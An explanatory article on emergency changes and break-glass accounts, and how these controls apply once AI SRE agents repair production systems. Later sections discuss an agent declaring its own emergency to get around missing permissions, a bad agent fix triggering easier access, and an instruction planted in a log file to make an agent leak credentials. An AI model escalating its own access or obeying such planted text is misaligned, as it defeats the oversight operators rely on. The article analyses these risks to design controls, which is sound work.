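# Emergency changes and break-glass access when AI agents repair production systems

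## Background: urgent fixes, normal controls and the agents that now make repairs

An emergency change is one that an organisation makes to a live computer system as soon as it can, usually to end an outage or close a security hole. Most organisations that run important systems require someone other than the author to review a change before it goes live. In an emergency, fewer people approve the fix, an engineer may borrow a more powerful account for an hour, and the detailed review happens afterwards. Software companies now sell AI agents that diagnose outages, and since 2026 several have also been able to apply the repair. The emergency procedures these agents encounter were written when only people made repairs.

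### Production, incidents and changes

"Production" means the live systems that customers or staff depend on, as opposed to the copies engineers use for development and testing. An incident is an unplanned interruption of a service or a loss in its quality, so a payment page that takes thirty seconds to load is an incident even if it still works. Atlassian's *What is IT change management* defines a change broadly, as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, directly or indirectly. Under this definition, a one-line edit to a firewall rule is a change, as is a new software release.

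Normally, the person who writes a change may not approve and release it alone. Auditors call this segregation of duties. A colleague can catch errors the author missed, and nobody can put a harmful or fraudulent change into production without someone else seeing it.

Much of the vocabulary comes from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, which sorts changes into three types:

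- A standard change is low-risk and repeatable, and the organisation approves the procedure once, in advance (replacing a failing router with an identical one).
- A normal change has no such pre-approved procedure, so somebody assesses and authorises it each time (moving to a new data centre).
- An emergency change answers an unexpected failure or threat and cannot wait in the usual queue (restoring a crashed server, installing a security patch).

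The change authority is whoever may approve a given change. Many organisations used to send every change to a committee, the change advisory board. ITIL 4 spreads the decision more widely. ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* lists peer review and automated approval in a software release pipeline among the possible authorities. ITIL 4 therefore already allows some approvals without a human, at least for routine work. Emergency changes get faster approval and, typically, a review afterwards.

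### Why urgency and checking conflict

Checking an urgent fix makes a second outage less likely but prolongs the current one. Atlassian justifies the fast track for emergency changes by arguing that a lengthy review carries more risk than a quick resolution. That is often true, but a rough calculation shows that it depends on how much the review prolongs the outage and how much it lowers the risk of another.

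Suppose a service is completely down and a colleague needs ten minutes to read the proposed fix. The check adds ten minutes to the outage. If a bad fix would cause another hour of outage, the check is worth the wait only if it lowers the chance of a bad fix by more than one in six (ten minutes divided by sixty). The price of downtime doesn't change this threshold, because it applies equally to the delay and the second outage. Atlassian cites a Gartner figure of more than $300,000 an hour at many organisations, which puts the cost of the ten minutes above $50,000, but the second outage would cost the same amount per minute. The threshold does depend on how much harm a bad fix could do. If the fix would take ten hours to undo, the check only has to lower the risk by more than one in sixty, and if it would destroy data for good, almost any check is worth the wait. A deletion therefore needs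 more checking than a restart, even when the same alarm prompts both.

An urgent fix at iLert, a German company that sells incident-response software, caused an outage of its own. Birol Yildiz, its chief executive, described the case in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*. iLert had hired an outside firm to attack a test copy of its platform. The firm found that an attacker could use the status pages, where iLert's customers publish figures about the health of their own services, to send requests to iLert's internal systems. iLert tries to fix such findings within the same week so that the testers can confirm the repair before they write their report. Its engineers applied a network policy to stop the component that fetches the figures from reaching anything internal. The policy was too broad and also cut the service off from its own database, so the figures on customers'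 status pages stopped updating. The deadline came from the security hole and the testers' timetable, as no service was down when the week began.

### Permission to change and power to change

An urgent fix needs both permission to alter the system and an account that can technically make the alteration, and people often confuse the two. In an emergency change, the change authority grants permission faster than usual. Emergency access means having an account that can make the change. One well-known form is break-glass access, which is powerful access that an organisation keeps for emergencies. Using it sets off an alarm, and the user must explain the use afterwards.

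An emergency change and break-glass access can each occur without the other. An on-call engineer may have full approval for a database repair at night but be unable to make it, because only the database team's accounts can write to that database. An administrator whose everyday account can alter anything always has that power, known as standing access, whether or not anyone has approved a change. An engineer may also break the glass to read a protected log, which is emergency access without a change. From here on, "the emergency route" means the emergency change procedure and the stronger access together.

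A software agent's access rights and the approval it needs can be separate settings. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested an agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS). He gave it a role, or set of access rights, that covered nearly everything in the account except identity and credential management. An operator still had to approve each write, and Takayama explains that an approved operation fails if the role lacks the right to perform it. An organisation therefore has to review both its approval records and its access lists to know what such an agent can do.

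### From alert to verified repair

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the discipline of keeping large services running. Google developed it more than twenty years ago, and many companies have since adopted it. An SRE agent is an AI system that does part of this job by investigating incidents and proposing or carrying out fixes.

Operations teams have long automated repairs by writing runbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for known problems, and having scripts execute them. An agent chooses the steps itself. On SE Radio, Yildiz defined an agent as a large language model that runs in a loop with access to tools and decides what to do next as results come in. He argues that runbooks fail on new kinds of incident. At iLert, for example, no runbook covered a security fix that cut a service off from its database.

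AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* says an investigation can begin from a ticketing system, a message from a monitoring tool or a manual request. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how a monitoring alarm can start one without human involvement. The alarm triggers a notification service, which passes the message to a small program that signs it and sends it to the agent.

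The agent then investigates. In the firewall example, it reads firewall logs, network traffic records, routing tables and recent configuration changes to look for the change that began blocking traffic. Yildiz described how iLert's agent would approach the status-page incident, given only a report that "metrics" had stopped working. Several unrelated services at iLert handle metrics, so the agent would list the running components, pick out candidates by name, search their logs for symptoms and find one that could not reach its database. It would then check recent deployments and merged code changes, and read the code itself where the description of a change was unclear.

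The agent then proposes a mitigation, an action that restores service without necessarily removing the cause, such as restarting a component, giving it more memory or rolling back to the previous version. If the agent is permitted and able to carry out the action, it does so. The last step is verification, a check that the service has recovered, for which iLert uses a separate agent. In Takayama's test, a missing network route had broken a demonstration application. The agent proposed adding the route, he pressed "Approve", and the agent added it. He then checked the console himself to confirm that the route existed and that the application had recovered.

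Faster diagnosis puts more pressure on the human check that follows it. iLert wants its agent to finish the diagnosis within four minutes. Yildiz bases that target on his more demanding customers, who usually acknowledge an alert within two minutes, and adds two more for a person woken at night to reach a laptop. He says the agent sometimes takes ten minutes, and he estimates from anecdotal evidence that manual diagnosis takes roughly ten to 45 minutes. When the agent does meet the target, the engineer sits down to a finished diagnosis and a proposed fix, and most of the remaining delay is the engineer's own checking. This makes the check look like the bottleneck just when the engineer knows least about the incident.

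### How far the products had come by late 2026

Microsoft and AWS, two of the largest cloud providers, both released their agents for general use in March 2026. Microsoft announced general availability of its Azure SRE Agent on 10 March (Jain, 2026, *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent*). AWS launched a preview of DevOps Agent in December 2025 (AWS, 2025) and made it generally available on 31 March (AWS, 2026).

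At general availability, the AWS agent investigated and recommended but could not repair anything by itself. AWS added the rest over the summer, according to the dated log in its *What's new*. On 27 July it joined investigation and mitigation into one automated flow, with proposals that the operator can refine before applying them. On 25 August it added "directed actions", which are operations that an operator explicitly asks the agent to perform. Those that create or modify resources are off by default, and AWS logs every approval under the name of the operator who gave it. Takayama, who had followed the agent's permission updates, found that all the earlier ones extended only what the agent could read.

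His test, three days after that release, also showed that the new ability was still narrow. In his first scenario, he broke a database connection by deleting a firewall rule. The agent diagnosed the fault and produced a plan to restore the rule, but could not execute it. The role he had attached permitted the operation, but AWS had not included it in its list of supported actions.

Vendors announced more agents in the last weeks of the year. Honeycomb (2026), which sells monitoring tools, made its own SRE agents generally available on 1 December. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reports that AWS has introduced Ops Agent, a successor to DevOps Agent that also reviews changes before they reach production.

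Figures on actual use come mostly from the companies selling the agents. In its March announcement, Microsoft reported more than 1,300 agents working on its own services and more than 35,000 incidents mitigated. By 25 August, Microsoft (2026) claimed that agents were in use across over 3,000 internal services and had processed more than 1.5 million incidents, "up to 50%" of them resolved without human intervention. The two incident counts are not directly comparable, because an agent can process an incident without mitigating it, and "up to 50%" gives only a maximum. Even if the true figures are much lower, Microsoft is describing unattended resolution as a routine part of operations at one of the world's largest software companies.

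### Agents that advise, agents that wait for approval and agents that act alone

An advising agent diagnoses the incident and recommends a fix, which an engineer carries out with their own access. PagerDuty's *SRE Agent in MS Teams now available for Early Access* (2026) describes such an agent. The agent needs broad read access but no write access, so the ordinary emergency procedure still fits, and the engineer still requests permission and receives temporary elevated access. The new risk is that the engineer believes a wrong diagnosis.

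An agent that acts after approval is technically able to make changes but waits for a person to agree to each one. AWS's directed actions work this way, and so does iLert's agent when a customer gives it more than read access, although Yildiz describes even an "observe only" agent as able to offer actions that need just a click. Product labels are therefore a poor guide, and it is safer to ask which account makes the change and who has to agree first.

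An agent that acts alone diagnoses and repairs a fault without anyone approving the repair at the time. iLert can demonstrate the whole process, but Yildiz says the company always warns the audience not to try it at home. Other companies let agents act alone in live systems. Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE* that Google's agents investigate incidents and "in some cases" mitigate them autonomously. Microsoft lets each customer choose a setting between recommended actions and automated responses within limits.

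Even when an agent acts alone, somebody has approved a whole class of actions in advance. Yildiz expects iLert to move that way, with customers pre-approving a set of operations that the agent may then use freely. In ITIL's terms, this turns emergency work into a standard change. But the main argument for using an agent is that it can handle incidents nobody has foreseen, and nobody can pre-approve the right fix for an unforeseen incident. The best reply is that a familiar remedy may still work when the cause is new. A rollback often works whatever was wrong with the new version, and Yildiz counts it as low-risk in most cases. His own example is an exception, because rolling back iLert's network policy would have restored the status pages but reopened the security hole that the policy was meant to close.

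## Declaring an emergency and approving the change

ITIL's emergency procedure is for approving a fix while the service is down, when nobody has approved it in advance. Organisations write their own versions, but the steps are much the same. An engineer files a request, and somebody checks that the case is an emergency. One person or a small group then weighs the risk and decides whether to approve the change. If it is approved, the engineer makes the change and completes the record afterwards.

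### From the trigger to the finished record

Teams usually declare an emergency because a service has already failed. ServiceNow's *Change Management Process Guide* (2022) also covers a service that will fail soon unless someone acts. The University of Adelaide's *Emergency Change Management Process* accepts emergency requests to restore a service after a fault, which it calls "break-fix", or to prevent a foreseen major impact on a business-critical system. Its example of prevention is a security patch that stops a virus outbreak. Micro Focus' *Emergency Change (process ST 2.4)* is stricter and reserves the procedure for errors that are already harming the business severely. Read literally, this rule would exclude a patch applied before an outbreak.

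The request describes the change and the reasons for it. For a normal change, ServiceNow makes the requester fill in eighteen fields, including a justification, a test plan and a backout plan (instructions for undoing the change). The University of Adelaide expects a complete form even in an emergency. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Change Management System Process Guide* (VCU Technology Services, 2016) asks for the same documentation for an emergency change as for any other, but lets engineers supply it up to one business day after the work.

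Somebody then has to decide whether the case is an emergency. The University of Adelaide says a break-fix request should be linked to a Priority 1 or Priority 2 incident (the grades most organisations use for their most urgent incidents) logged by the Service Desk. This provides evidence from outside the requesting team, so an engineer can't create an emergency just by choosing that option on a form. The rule doesn't cover preventive requests, because nothing has failed yet, so reviewers have to rely mostly on the requester's forecast.

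To decide whether a change is an emergency, VCU Technology Services asks whether it restores service immediately, whether it fixes an existing problem immediately, and whether it must go in at once because nobody recognised the need early enough for the regular process. The last criterion is loose, because a change that is urgent only because a team planned badly could also meet it. But VCU forbids using the emergency label to avoid the normal lead time, which is twenty business days for its riskiest changes.

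Joe the IT Guy proposes a blunter test in *Emergency Changes*, a blog for people who run IT services: "What happens if we don't do it?" He thinks the answer needs both technical and business input. Isambard's *Emergency Changes*, written for the team behind a British supercomputing service, includes a similar question and another about whether the harm can be reduced some other way. At Micro Focus, a request that fails the test becomes a normal change and joins the ordinary queue.

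Organisations shorten the risk assessment in different ways. At ServiceNow, an emergency request goes to the board without the check that the owner of the affected service makes on a normal request. At Isambard, people answer the usual questions aloud in a meeting while one of them takes notes. They discuss what could go wrong, which other systems the change might affect, who will do each step and what happens if it fails. Micro Focus allows less testing, or in extreme cases none. BMC, another vendor of IT management software, says the emergency board has to decide whether testing is worth the time.

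Joe the IT Guy suggests working out the latest time the fix could start and still prevent the damage, then using all the time until then to reach a better decision. This suits a security patch with a known deadline but is less useful when customers already can't pay.

The number of approvers varies widely. The University of Central Florida's IT department sends emergency changes to an emergency change advisory board (ECAB), under a procedure last revised in 2023 (UCF IT, 2016). The board has at least two members of the regular change board plus the change owner, who coordinates and documents the change. During working hours, the owner submits a record and contacts the change manager, who has to approve it first. The owner then invites every ECAB member to an online meeting and keeps calling or texting until at least two respond. The owner or a technical expert presents the change, and the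 members approve or reject it. By then, at least three people besides the owner have normally looked at it.

Outside working hours, the Manager on Duty may approve the change alone "if comfortable", or convene the board if not. The same database repair could therefore have three reviewers during working hours but only one at night. VCU Technology Services instead bases the number of approvers on the change's impact. One person can approve a lower-impact emergency change, while a high-impact one also needs an ECAB. Impact seems a better basis, since a deletion is no safer at night. ServiceNow requires approval only from the service owner, who decides on behalf of everyone who would normally approve.

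Sometimes engineers can't reach anyone with the authority to approve a change. Isambard tells its engineers to try the chair or deputy of the change board, then the leadership team, and if that fails, to gather as many colleagues as seems appropriate. ServiceNow allows a "retroactive change" when there isn't even time to file a request. The engineer makes the change first, then enters a record with start and end times in the past.

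### What an emergency can and cannot waive

Emergency change procedures shorten the risk assessment, require fewer approvers, and often postpone the paperwork. Some can also drop testing and even prior approval. ServiceNow recommends that the change team review every retroactive change, both to catch misuse and to find out why it couldn't wait for approval.

An emergency change still needs review by someone other than the person who made it, at the latest after implementation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) requires financial firms in the EU to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. The same article requires adequate safeguards for emergency changes, and procedures to document, reassess and approve them after implementation. A bank can therefore postpone part of the review until after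 the fix, but it cannot let the engineer who made the fix be the only person to review it.

Internal auditors look for the same separation. *IT Change Management*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, tells them to check that implementers did not authorise their own changes, and lists emergency changes among the areas that every change management audit should cover. The institute accepts that some organisations cannot fully separate these duties, and expects them to monitor for unauthorised changes instead.

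### ITIL's retreat from approval boards

The emergency change advisory board (ECAB) comes from older versions of ITIL. Joe the IT Guy recalls that it was often a "rubber stamp" that protected the change manager from blame, and he finds no mention of it in ITIL 4's guidance on changes. According to a passage he quotes from that guidance, change boards "often become bottlenecks". Karu (2023), a member of the team that revised ITIL's practice guides, writes that organisations wrongly turned an advisory board into an approval board, and that people came to see it as slowing change down.

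Under ITIL 4, an emergency change needs a change authority like any other change. BMC explains that this authority can differ from the usual one and is typically smaller, so that it can approve faster. A single approver who knows the system well can judge the fix without convening a meeting, but nobody provides a second opinion. The emergency change advisory board (ECAB) is no longer part of the guidance, though UCF IT was still revising its ECAB procedure four years after ITIL 4 appeared.

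ITIL Version 5 (2026) initially did not change the emergency procedure. Roman Jouravlev, who is responsible for developing ITIL, explains in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* that the practice guides were unchanged at launch. PeopleCert, which owns ITIL, planned to update them in the second half of 2026 and add established uses of AI to some of them. It also publishes a book on AI governance, separate from the core guidance. ITIL v5 Compass' *Change Enablement*, an unofficial summary, describes emergency changes much as ITIL 4 does.

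Version 5's additions on AI seem to concern preparation. Alstrom (2026), in *ITIL 5, AI, and the New Shape of Change Enablement*, describes a small team whose AI assistant prompts the team to consider risks, produces a rollback checklist and drafts a message to users. He wants AI to support people's confidence in a change, not replace it. In his example, the update is planned and people make the decisions. Neither he nor Jouravlev discusses who may declare an emergency when software has found the fault.

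### Who declares the emergency when an agent finds the fault

Google's classification of its own agents also does not treat declaring an emergency as a separate task. Malesevic and Heiser describe five levels of autonomy, from L0 to L4, which depend on whether a human or the system monitors, investigates, approves, carries out the change and directs a repair of several steps. L2 agents wait for approval, and L3 agents act alone in specific, well-defined scenarios. Who declares an emergency hardly matters while the agent keeps to actions that people have approved in advance, but it does matter once a declaration brings lighter approval or an account with more privileges.

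The most cautious design leaves the declaration to a person. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) walks through a simulated outage handled roughly this way. An alert pages an engineer, who opens the agent. The agent gathers data and proposes a restart, which the engineer reviews and approves. The restart fails, and the agent helps him trace the fault to a recent configuration change. However, a person adds little if they only read the agent's summary and agree. The engineer should also look at something the agent didn't write, such as the error-rate graph or the result of a test purchase. This design also has to wait for an engineer, who may be asleep. Google's engineers typically have five minutes just to acknowledge a page.

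A company can avoid that wait by letting a monitoring rule declare the emergency. For example, its engineers might set the monitoring system to open a Priority 1 incident and start the emergency procedure if more than a fifth of checkout attempts fail for two minutes. The rule then supplies evidence from outside the team that wants to make the change, as the Service Desk does at the University of Adelaide. The European Commission's criteria for starting an incident response would be a reasonable basis for such rules. They include harm to transactions, unavailable systems, data loss and signs of malicious activity, and firms must also consider how critical the affected service is.

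Such a rule is independent only if the agent cannot change the threshold or the measurements behind it. A bad repair by the agent could also raise the error rate, which may trigger the rule and give the agent easier access because it had made things worse. Failures that begin just after an agent's change should therefore go to a person.

Malesevic and Heiser point out that conventional alert rules detect only known kinds of failure, and that a new feature launch can look like a fault. Somebody still has to approve the proposed fix separately, because a rule can establish that customers cannot pay but not that the fix is the right one.

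In the third design, the agent reads the evidence, concludes that there is an emergency and opens the emergency route for itself. The agent therefore both requests the access and certifies the need for it. Procedures written for people avoid this where they can. VCU Technology Services, for example, does not let an emergency change begin until an approver has acknowledged that an emergency exists. An engineer who makes a retroactive change judges the need alone, but must explain that judgement to colleagues the next day and may lose their trust.

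Even without malice, an agent may declare an emergency when there isn't one. An agent told to restore a service may lack permission for the fix it has chosen. If declaring an emergency would get around that, the agent has a reason to declare one. Honest mistakes are also a problem, because one misread log can lead the agent both to choose the wrong fix and to believe that the fix is urgent. The emergency test then fails when the fix is wrong, which is when the test is most needed.

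Suppose, for illustration, that an agent mistakes five of every 100 alerts for emergencies, and an outside check catches nine in ten of those mistakes. The emergency route then opens wrongly once in 200 alerts, compared with once in 20 if the agent certifies its own emergencies. The check helps less if it relies on the same faulty data as the agent, because false telemetry (the measurements and logs that systems send out) can mislead any agent that relies on it.

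Agents should be free to raise the alarm, but a person or an outside rule should decide whether it opens the emergency route. The best argument for letting agents declare emergencies themselves is that an agent may recognise a serious failure that no rule covers, at an hour when nobody is watching. Even then, the agent can wake someone without declaring an emergency. If it is wrong, an engineer loses some sleep, but the controls on the live system aren't weakened as they would be by a false declaration.

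### A checkout failure at 02:10

Suppose an online shop's checkout service stops taking payments at 02:10 because of a faulty configuration release. In the human-run procedure, the on-call engineer finds the cause, and a single manager on duty approves the fix, as UCF IT allows at night. In the agent-assisted procedure, an agent investigates and prepares the request. The on-call engineer is the named approver, so the company must have given her that authority beforehand. She declares the emergency in both procedures.

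All the times are illustrative. The five minutes for acknowledging the page match Carlesso and Medrano Llamas's target. The agent's four minutes are iLert's target for a diagnosis, and the engineer's twenty fall within iLert's estimate for manual work.

| Step | Human-run procedure | Agent prepares, engineer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout fails | 02:10 | 02:10 |
| Monitoring opens a Priority 1 incident and pages the engineer | 02:12 | 02:12 (the agent also starts) |
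| Cause found | 02:41 | 02:16 |
| Request ready | 02:46 | 02:16 |
| Engineer acknowledges the page | 02:17 | 02:17 |
| Engineer is at her laptop | 02:19 | 02:19 |
| Engineer confirms the failure and declares an emergency | 02:21 | 02:21 |
| Approver starts to review the fix | 02:49 (manager) | 02:21 (engineer) |
| Approver agrees | 02:54 | 02:27 |
| Rollback starts | 02:56 | 02:28 |
| Engineer confirms that payments work | 03:01 | 02:33 |
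| Engineer completes the record | Next business day | Next business day |
| Length of outage | 51 minutes | 23 minutes |

The agent's procedure is 28 minutes faster. It saves 25 minutes by having the diagnosis and the request ready when the engineer sits down, and three more because nobody has to reach the manager. But only one person considers the fix, whereas two do in the human-run procedure. If the company also wants the manager's approval, that adds eight minutes and the outage lasts 31 minutes, which is still 20 minutes shorter than without the agent.

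Who declares the emergency makes little difference to how quickly payments are restored. If the monitoring rule had declared it at 02:12, or the agent at 02:16, the engineer would still have reached her laptop at 02:19. She could then have gone straight to the proposed fix, saving two minutes. A bigger gain is possible only if the agent also acts without her approval. It could then start the rollback at 02:17 and have payments working by 02:22, eleven minutes sooner than in the table, but nobody would have checked the fix.

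The agent's draft may also be wrong. If the engineer spots this at 02:27, rejects it and follows the human-run procedure from diagnosis onwards, payments return at 03:07, six minutes later than without the agent. If she doesn't spot it, she approves a wrong fix while the checkout is still down.

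## Firefighter IDs and break-glass accounts

After a manager approves a rollback, the engineer still needs an account that can carry it out. If her ordinary login works but lacks the rights, the organisation can lend her a stronger account for an hour. SAP, the business-software company, calls such an account a firefighter ID. If the login system itself has failed, she can't sign in to use extra rights, so organisations keep a last-resort account that works without that system. People often call both "break-glass" accounts, but they need nearly opposite settings, because a borrowed account should expire quickly and a last-resort account should not expire before somebody needs it.

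### How SAP lends a firefighter ID

Many companies run their accounting, purchasing and payroll on SAP's software. Segregation of duties applies there too, so the employee who registers a supplier shouldn't also be able to pay it. Frank Rambo, a manager at SAP, explains in Mastering SAP that this separation erodes because staff sometimes need extra rights for unusual tasks, such as closing the books at the end of a period, and companies tend to grant them permanently. Firefighter IDs move the dangerous rights out of everyday accounts and into a few special ones that staff can borrow.

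The firefighter is the person who borrows the ID. Each ID also has an owner, who decides which people may use it, and a controller, who reviews the log of what they did. Rambo wants the owner and controller to come from the part of the business that the ID's rights affect most, because otherwise they won't know enough to judge the log. Someone in accounts payable can tell an odd payment correction from a normal one, which a system administrator often can't.

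Suppose a payment run to suppliers stops halfway, and the analyst repairing it needs rights that she doesn't have. She requests the payments firefighter ID. In the most common set-up, the ID's owner is the only approver, and the software grants access automatically once the owner approves. The approval covers the analyst rather than the particular repair, so she can open any number of sessions at any time until the assignment expires. Mahamud's *Emergency Access Management* lists a setting for the default length of an assignment, which SAP counts in days. A consultant writing for SAP Community has closed audit gaps for clients partly by assigning IDs for hours instead.

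The analyst logs on to SAP's central access system under her own name and opens a screen that lists the IDs available to her. She clicks "Logon", picks a reason code, such as "System Maintenance", from a fixed list, and types what has happened and what she expects to do. A new window opens in the payment system with the ID's rights. The ID turns red on her colleagues' screens, and none of them can use it until she finishes. A colleague with a more urgent problem can message her or end her session. If the repair requires something she didn't expect, she adds it to her statement. When she closes the window, she checks the ID back in and it turns green.

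A background job then collects the log, usually at regular intervals. The access system does not record the repair, so it relies on what the payment system has logged. It combines these records into one report for the controller to examine after the repair. The company can send the report as a task or by email, or leave it on a screen for the controller to look up. Rambo prefers the task because only that option requires controllers to sign off the report and leaves proof that they did.

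The log has gaps that matter in an investigation. SAP PRESS's *Emergency Access Management with SAP GRC* warns that the log includes edits to database tables only if the company has switched on table logging, which is off by default. The log records changes but not viewing, so a firefighter who only reads salaries may leave little trace in it. If the analyst can log in to the payment system directly with the firefighter ID, she never sees the screen where she would have to enter a reason. The consultant on SAP Community calls this one of the major audit issues and points to an SAP fix.

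Rambo describes ID-based firefighting, which he thinks is the more popular form. In role-based firefighting, the analyst logs in to the payment system under her own name, and her account has an extra role with the emergency rights. The payment system's records then show her name, whereas with a firefighter ID somebody has to match the session to the borrower. But her emergency work and her ordinary work appear under the same name, which makes them harder to separate. SAP's software supports only one of the two forms at a time.

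Either way, borrowing a firefighter ID normally depends on other systems. If the central access system is down, nobody can borrow an ID through it. SAP PRESS describes SAP's decentralised version, which addresses this by letting firefighters start a session from the affected system itself. This helps only while they can still reach that system.

### Getting in when the login or the network has failed

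On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about seven hours. Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice-president of infrastructure, published an account the next day (Facebook, 2021). During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command meant to measure spare capacity, and it disconnected the company's data centres from one another. A tool that checks such commands should have blocked it, but had a bug. The servers that provide Facebook's internet addresses then lost contact with the data centres. They were programmed to treat this as a sign of a fault, so they withdrew from the internet.

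Facebook's engineers now had to repair the network without the access it normally gave them. They couldn't reach the data centres in the normal way, and many diagnostic tools that relied on the same address system had stopped working. Facebook's separate "out-of-band" network, meant for such cases, was also down. The company sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security and tamper-resistant hardware slowed them further. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* adds that staff were locked out of their offices. Communications of the ACM cites news reports that engineers could not get into the data centres at all. Janardhan mentions no office lockout and describes entry to the data centres as slow, not impossible.

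Janardhan thinks better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. He may be right about the doors and the hardware. The more serious weakness was that the spare network failed along with the main one, for reasons he doesn't explain. If it had kept working, the engineers could probably have started the repair from their desks. Facebook had practised restarting after large failures, which helped once the network was back, but it had never practised losing the whole network.

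Microsoft publishes advice on avoiding this kind of lockout from Entra ID, the login service that many companies use for Microsoft's cloud. A mobile outage, for example, can stop administrators from receiving login codes. An organisation can also lock itself out through a security measure. Suppose it removes all standing administrator access, so that everyone needs approval to activate the administrator role. If it hasn't named any approvers, the job falls to administrators whose role is already active, and if there are none, nobody can approve a request.

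Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts that permanently hold Global Administrator, the most powerful role in the service. The accounts should exist only in Microsoft's cloud, so that they don't depend on the organisation's own login servers. They should use a different sign-in method from the everyday administrator accounts, preferably a physical security key, and neither the key nor the account should expire from lack of use. The organisation should exempt them from any rule that could block a sign-in, such as one that requires a company-managed device, and store the keys in fireproof safes in separate places.

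These accounts are therefore very powerful and exempt from several normal protections. Microsoft compensates with two other controls. The first is an alert to other administrators at every sign-in, followed by a review of whether the emergency was real and the actions appropriate. The second is a drill at least every 90 days, which tests the accounts, the alert and the list of people allowed to use them. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* describes how an organisation that skips these drills can discover during a crisis that its credentials have expired or its alerts don't work.

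Google calls a way to bypass its authorisation system "breakglass". Staff might need it when, for example, a bad update wrongly denies many of them access. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend that in general only the SRE team should have breakglass access, and that it should be closely monitored and regularly tested. If it bypasses the checks on people and their devices, they say it should work only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security. But even good monitoring may reveal little, because a record that somebody opened a general-purpose command session doesn't show what they did in it, and a skilled insider can often evade the tools that record commands.

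Short-lived credentials are normally good practice, but in the book's chapter on recovery, Google calls them a "time bomb" if an outage outlasts them. If the login system fails at 16:30, an eight-hour credential issued at 09:00 expires 30 minutes later. In an outage as long as Facebook's, engineers would then have no access for the remaining six and a half hours. Google therefore accepts a longer lifetime for emergency credentials, despite the greater risk if somebody steals one. It also makes practice mandatory, because people under stress may fail to operate a tool they rarely use.

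### What HIPAA and NIST require

HIPAA, the main US law on health data, requires less than these companies recommend. eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, the text of the rule as of July 2026, requires hospitals and similar organisations to have "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". This covers access to patient data, such as a drug allergy during a power cut, but not changes to the system that stores it. The rule doesn't prescribe special accounts, alarms or time limits. HHS, the US health department, explains that access controls still apply in an emergency, though they may differ from the normal ones, and that organisations should set up the procedure beforehand.

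The same rule requires a unique name or number for each user and a way to record and examine activity. That is difficult to reconcile with Microsoft's default advice not to tie emergency accounts to any individual. HHS warns that shared usernames make it hard to tell who altered a record, or whether that person was an authorised user. A hospital would do better with Microsoft's other option, an individual emergency account for each administrator. If it prefers shared accounts, it should at least keep a signed record of who took which key from the safe.

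HHS proposed extensive changes to the HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the department has since moved its target for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) points out that the new date is only a projection.

SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST, uses "emergency account" for one that an organisation creates quickly in a crisis, possibly without the usual authorisation. The control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-2(2) Automated Temporary And Emergency Account Management* requires the system to remove or disable such an account automatically after a period the organisation has set. NIST includes this control in its baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems.

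NIST separates these from "accounts of last resort", which people use in situations such as a network outage. According to the discussion that ATO Pathways reproduces, such accounts stay available and are exempt from automatic disabling. Microsoft uses "emergency access account" for what NIST calls an account of last resort, so an administrator could mistakenly apply the automatic removal rule to it and delete the account needed to regain access. NIST also expects organisations to change shared credentials when somebody leaves the group, as Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings* shows. Microsoft's advice to change the safe combination serves the same purpose.

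### Whose name is in the log

The quickest way to give an SRE agent emergency access is to let it work through the on-call engineer's firefighter session. The log records her name against every command, even those the agent chose and she never saw. If some suppliers' bank details are later found to be wrong, the controller can't tell from the log whether they were changed by the engineer, the agent, or a thief who had taken control of either. HHS describes the same problem when people share accounts, and adds that a malicious insider can hide behind a shared account. A dishonest engineer could make the change herself and blame the agent.

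Giving the agent its own account avoids most of this. HIPAA's access rule already covers "persons or software programs" that have been granted access, so giving rights to software is not new in hospitals. The log should record two names, the agent's for the action and a person's for the request or approval. AWS already records approvals under the operator's name. If the log held only the agent's name, the company would know which program made the change but not who allowed it.

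On SAP's logon form, firefighters declare the transaction codes they plan to run. A consultant on SAP Community says people often enter the wrong ones, and describes an extension that compares the declared codes with those the firefighter ran. An agent could be required to submit its plan in the same form, and software could flag every departure from it. The typed reason would be less useful to the controller, because a language model can write a clear explanation of a fault it has misunderstood, whereas a clear explanation from an engineer is some evidence that she understood the fault.

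### Secrets that an agent can repeat

A language model's context consists of its instructions, the log extracts it reads and the results of its commands, and the model can repeat any of it. If a script passes the model the password of a firefighter ID, the password may turn up in an incident summary, a ticket or a stored transcript. An attacker could also plant a sentence in a log file that tells the agent to include its credentials in its next message. People can leak passwords too, but they wouldn't normally follow an instruction they found in a log file.

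The remedy is to let the agent use a key without being able to read it. For ordinary software, Entra administrators have debated whether an application's own identity, which Microsoft calls a service principal, should serve as a backup to the human last-resort accounts. *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account* (2025) describes how to set this up with a dedicated application, a private key that never leaves a hardware device, an immediate alert at every sign-in and a separate system to check that the alerting works. The author also polled other practitioners, and the 817 votes showed no clear consensus.

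The hardware device would stop the key from leaking through an agent's context, since the model would have no text to repeat. It wouldn't stop misuse, because software can't use a key in a safe until somebody fetches it, so the device would have to stay connected for an agent to hold the account. The agent would then have standing access, with an alarm when the account is used, and anyone who gained control of the agent could sign in as Global Administrator without seeing the key.

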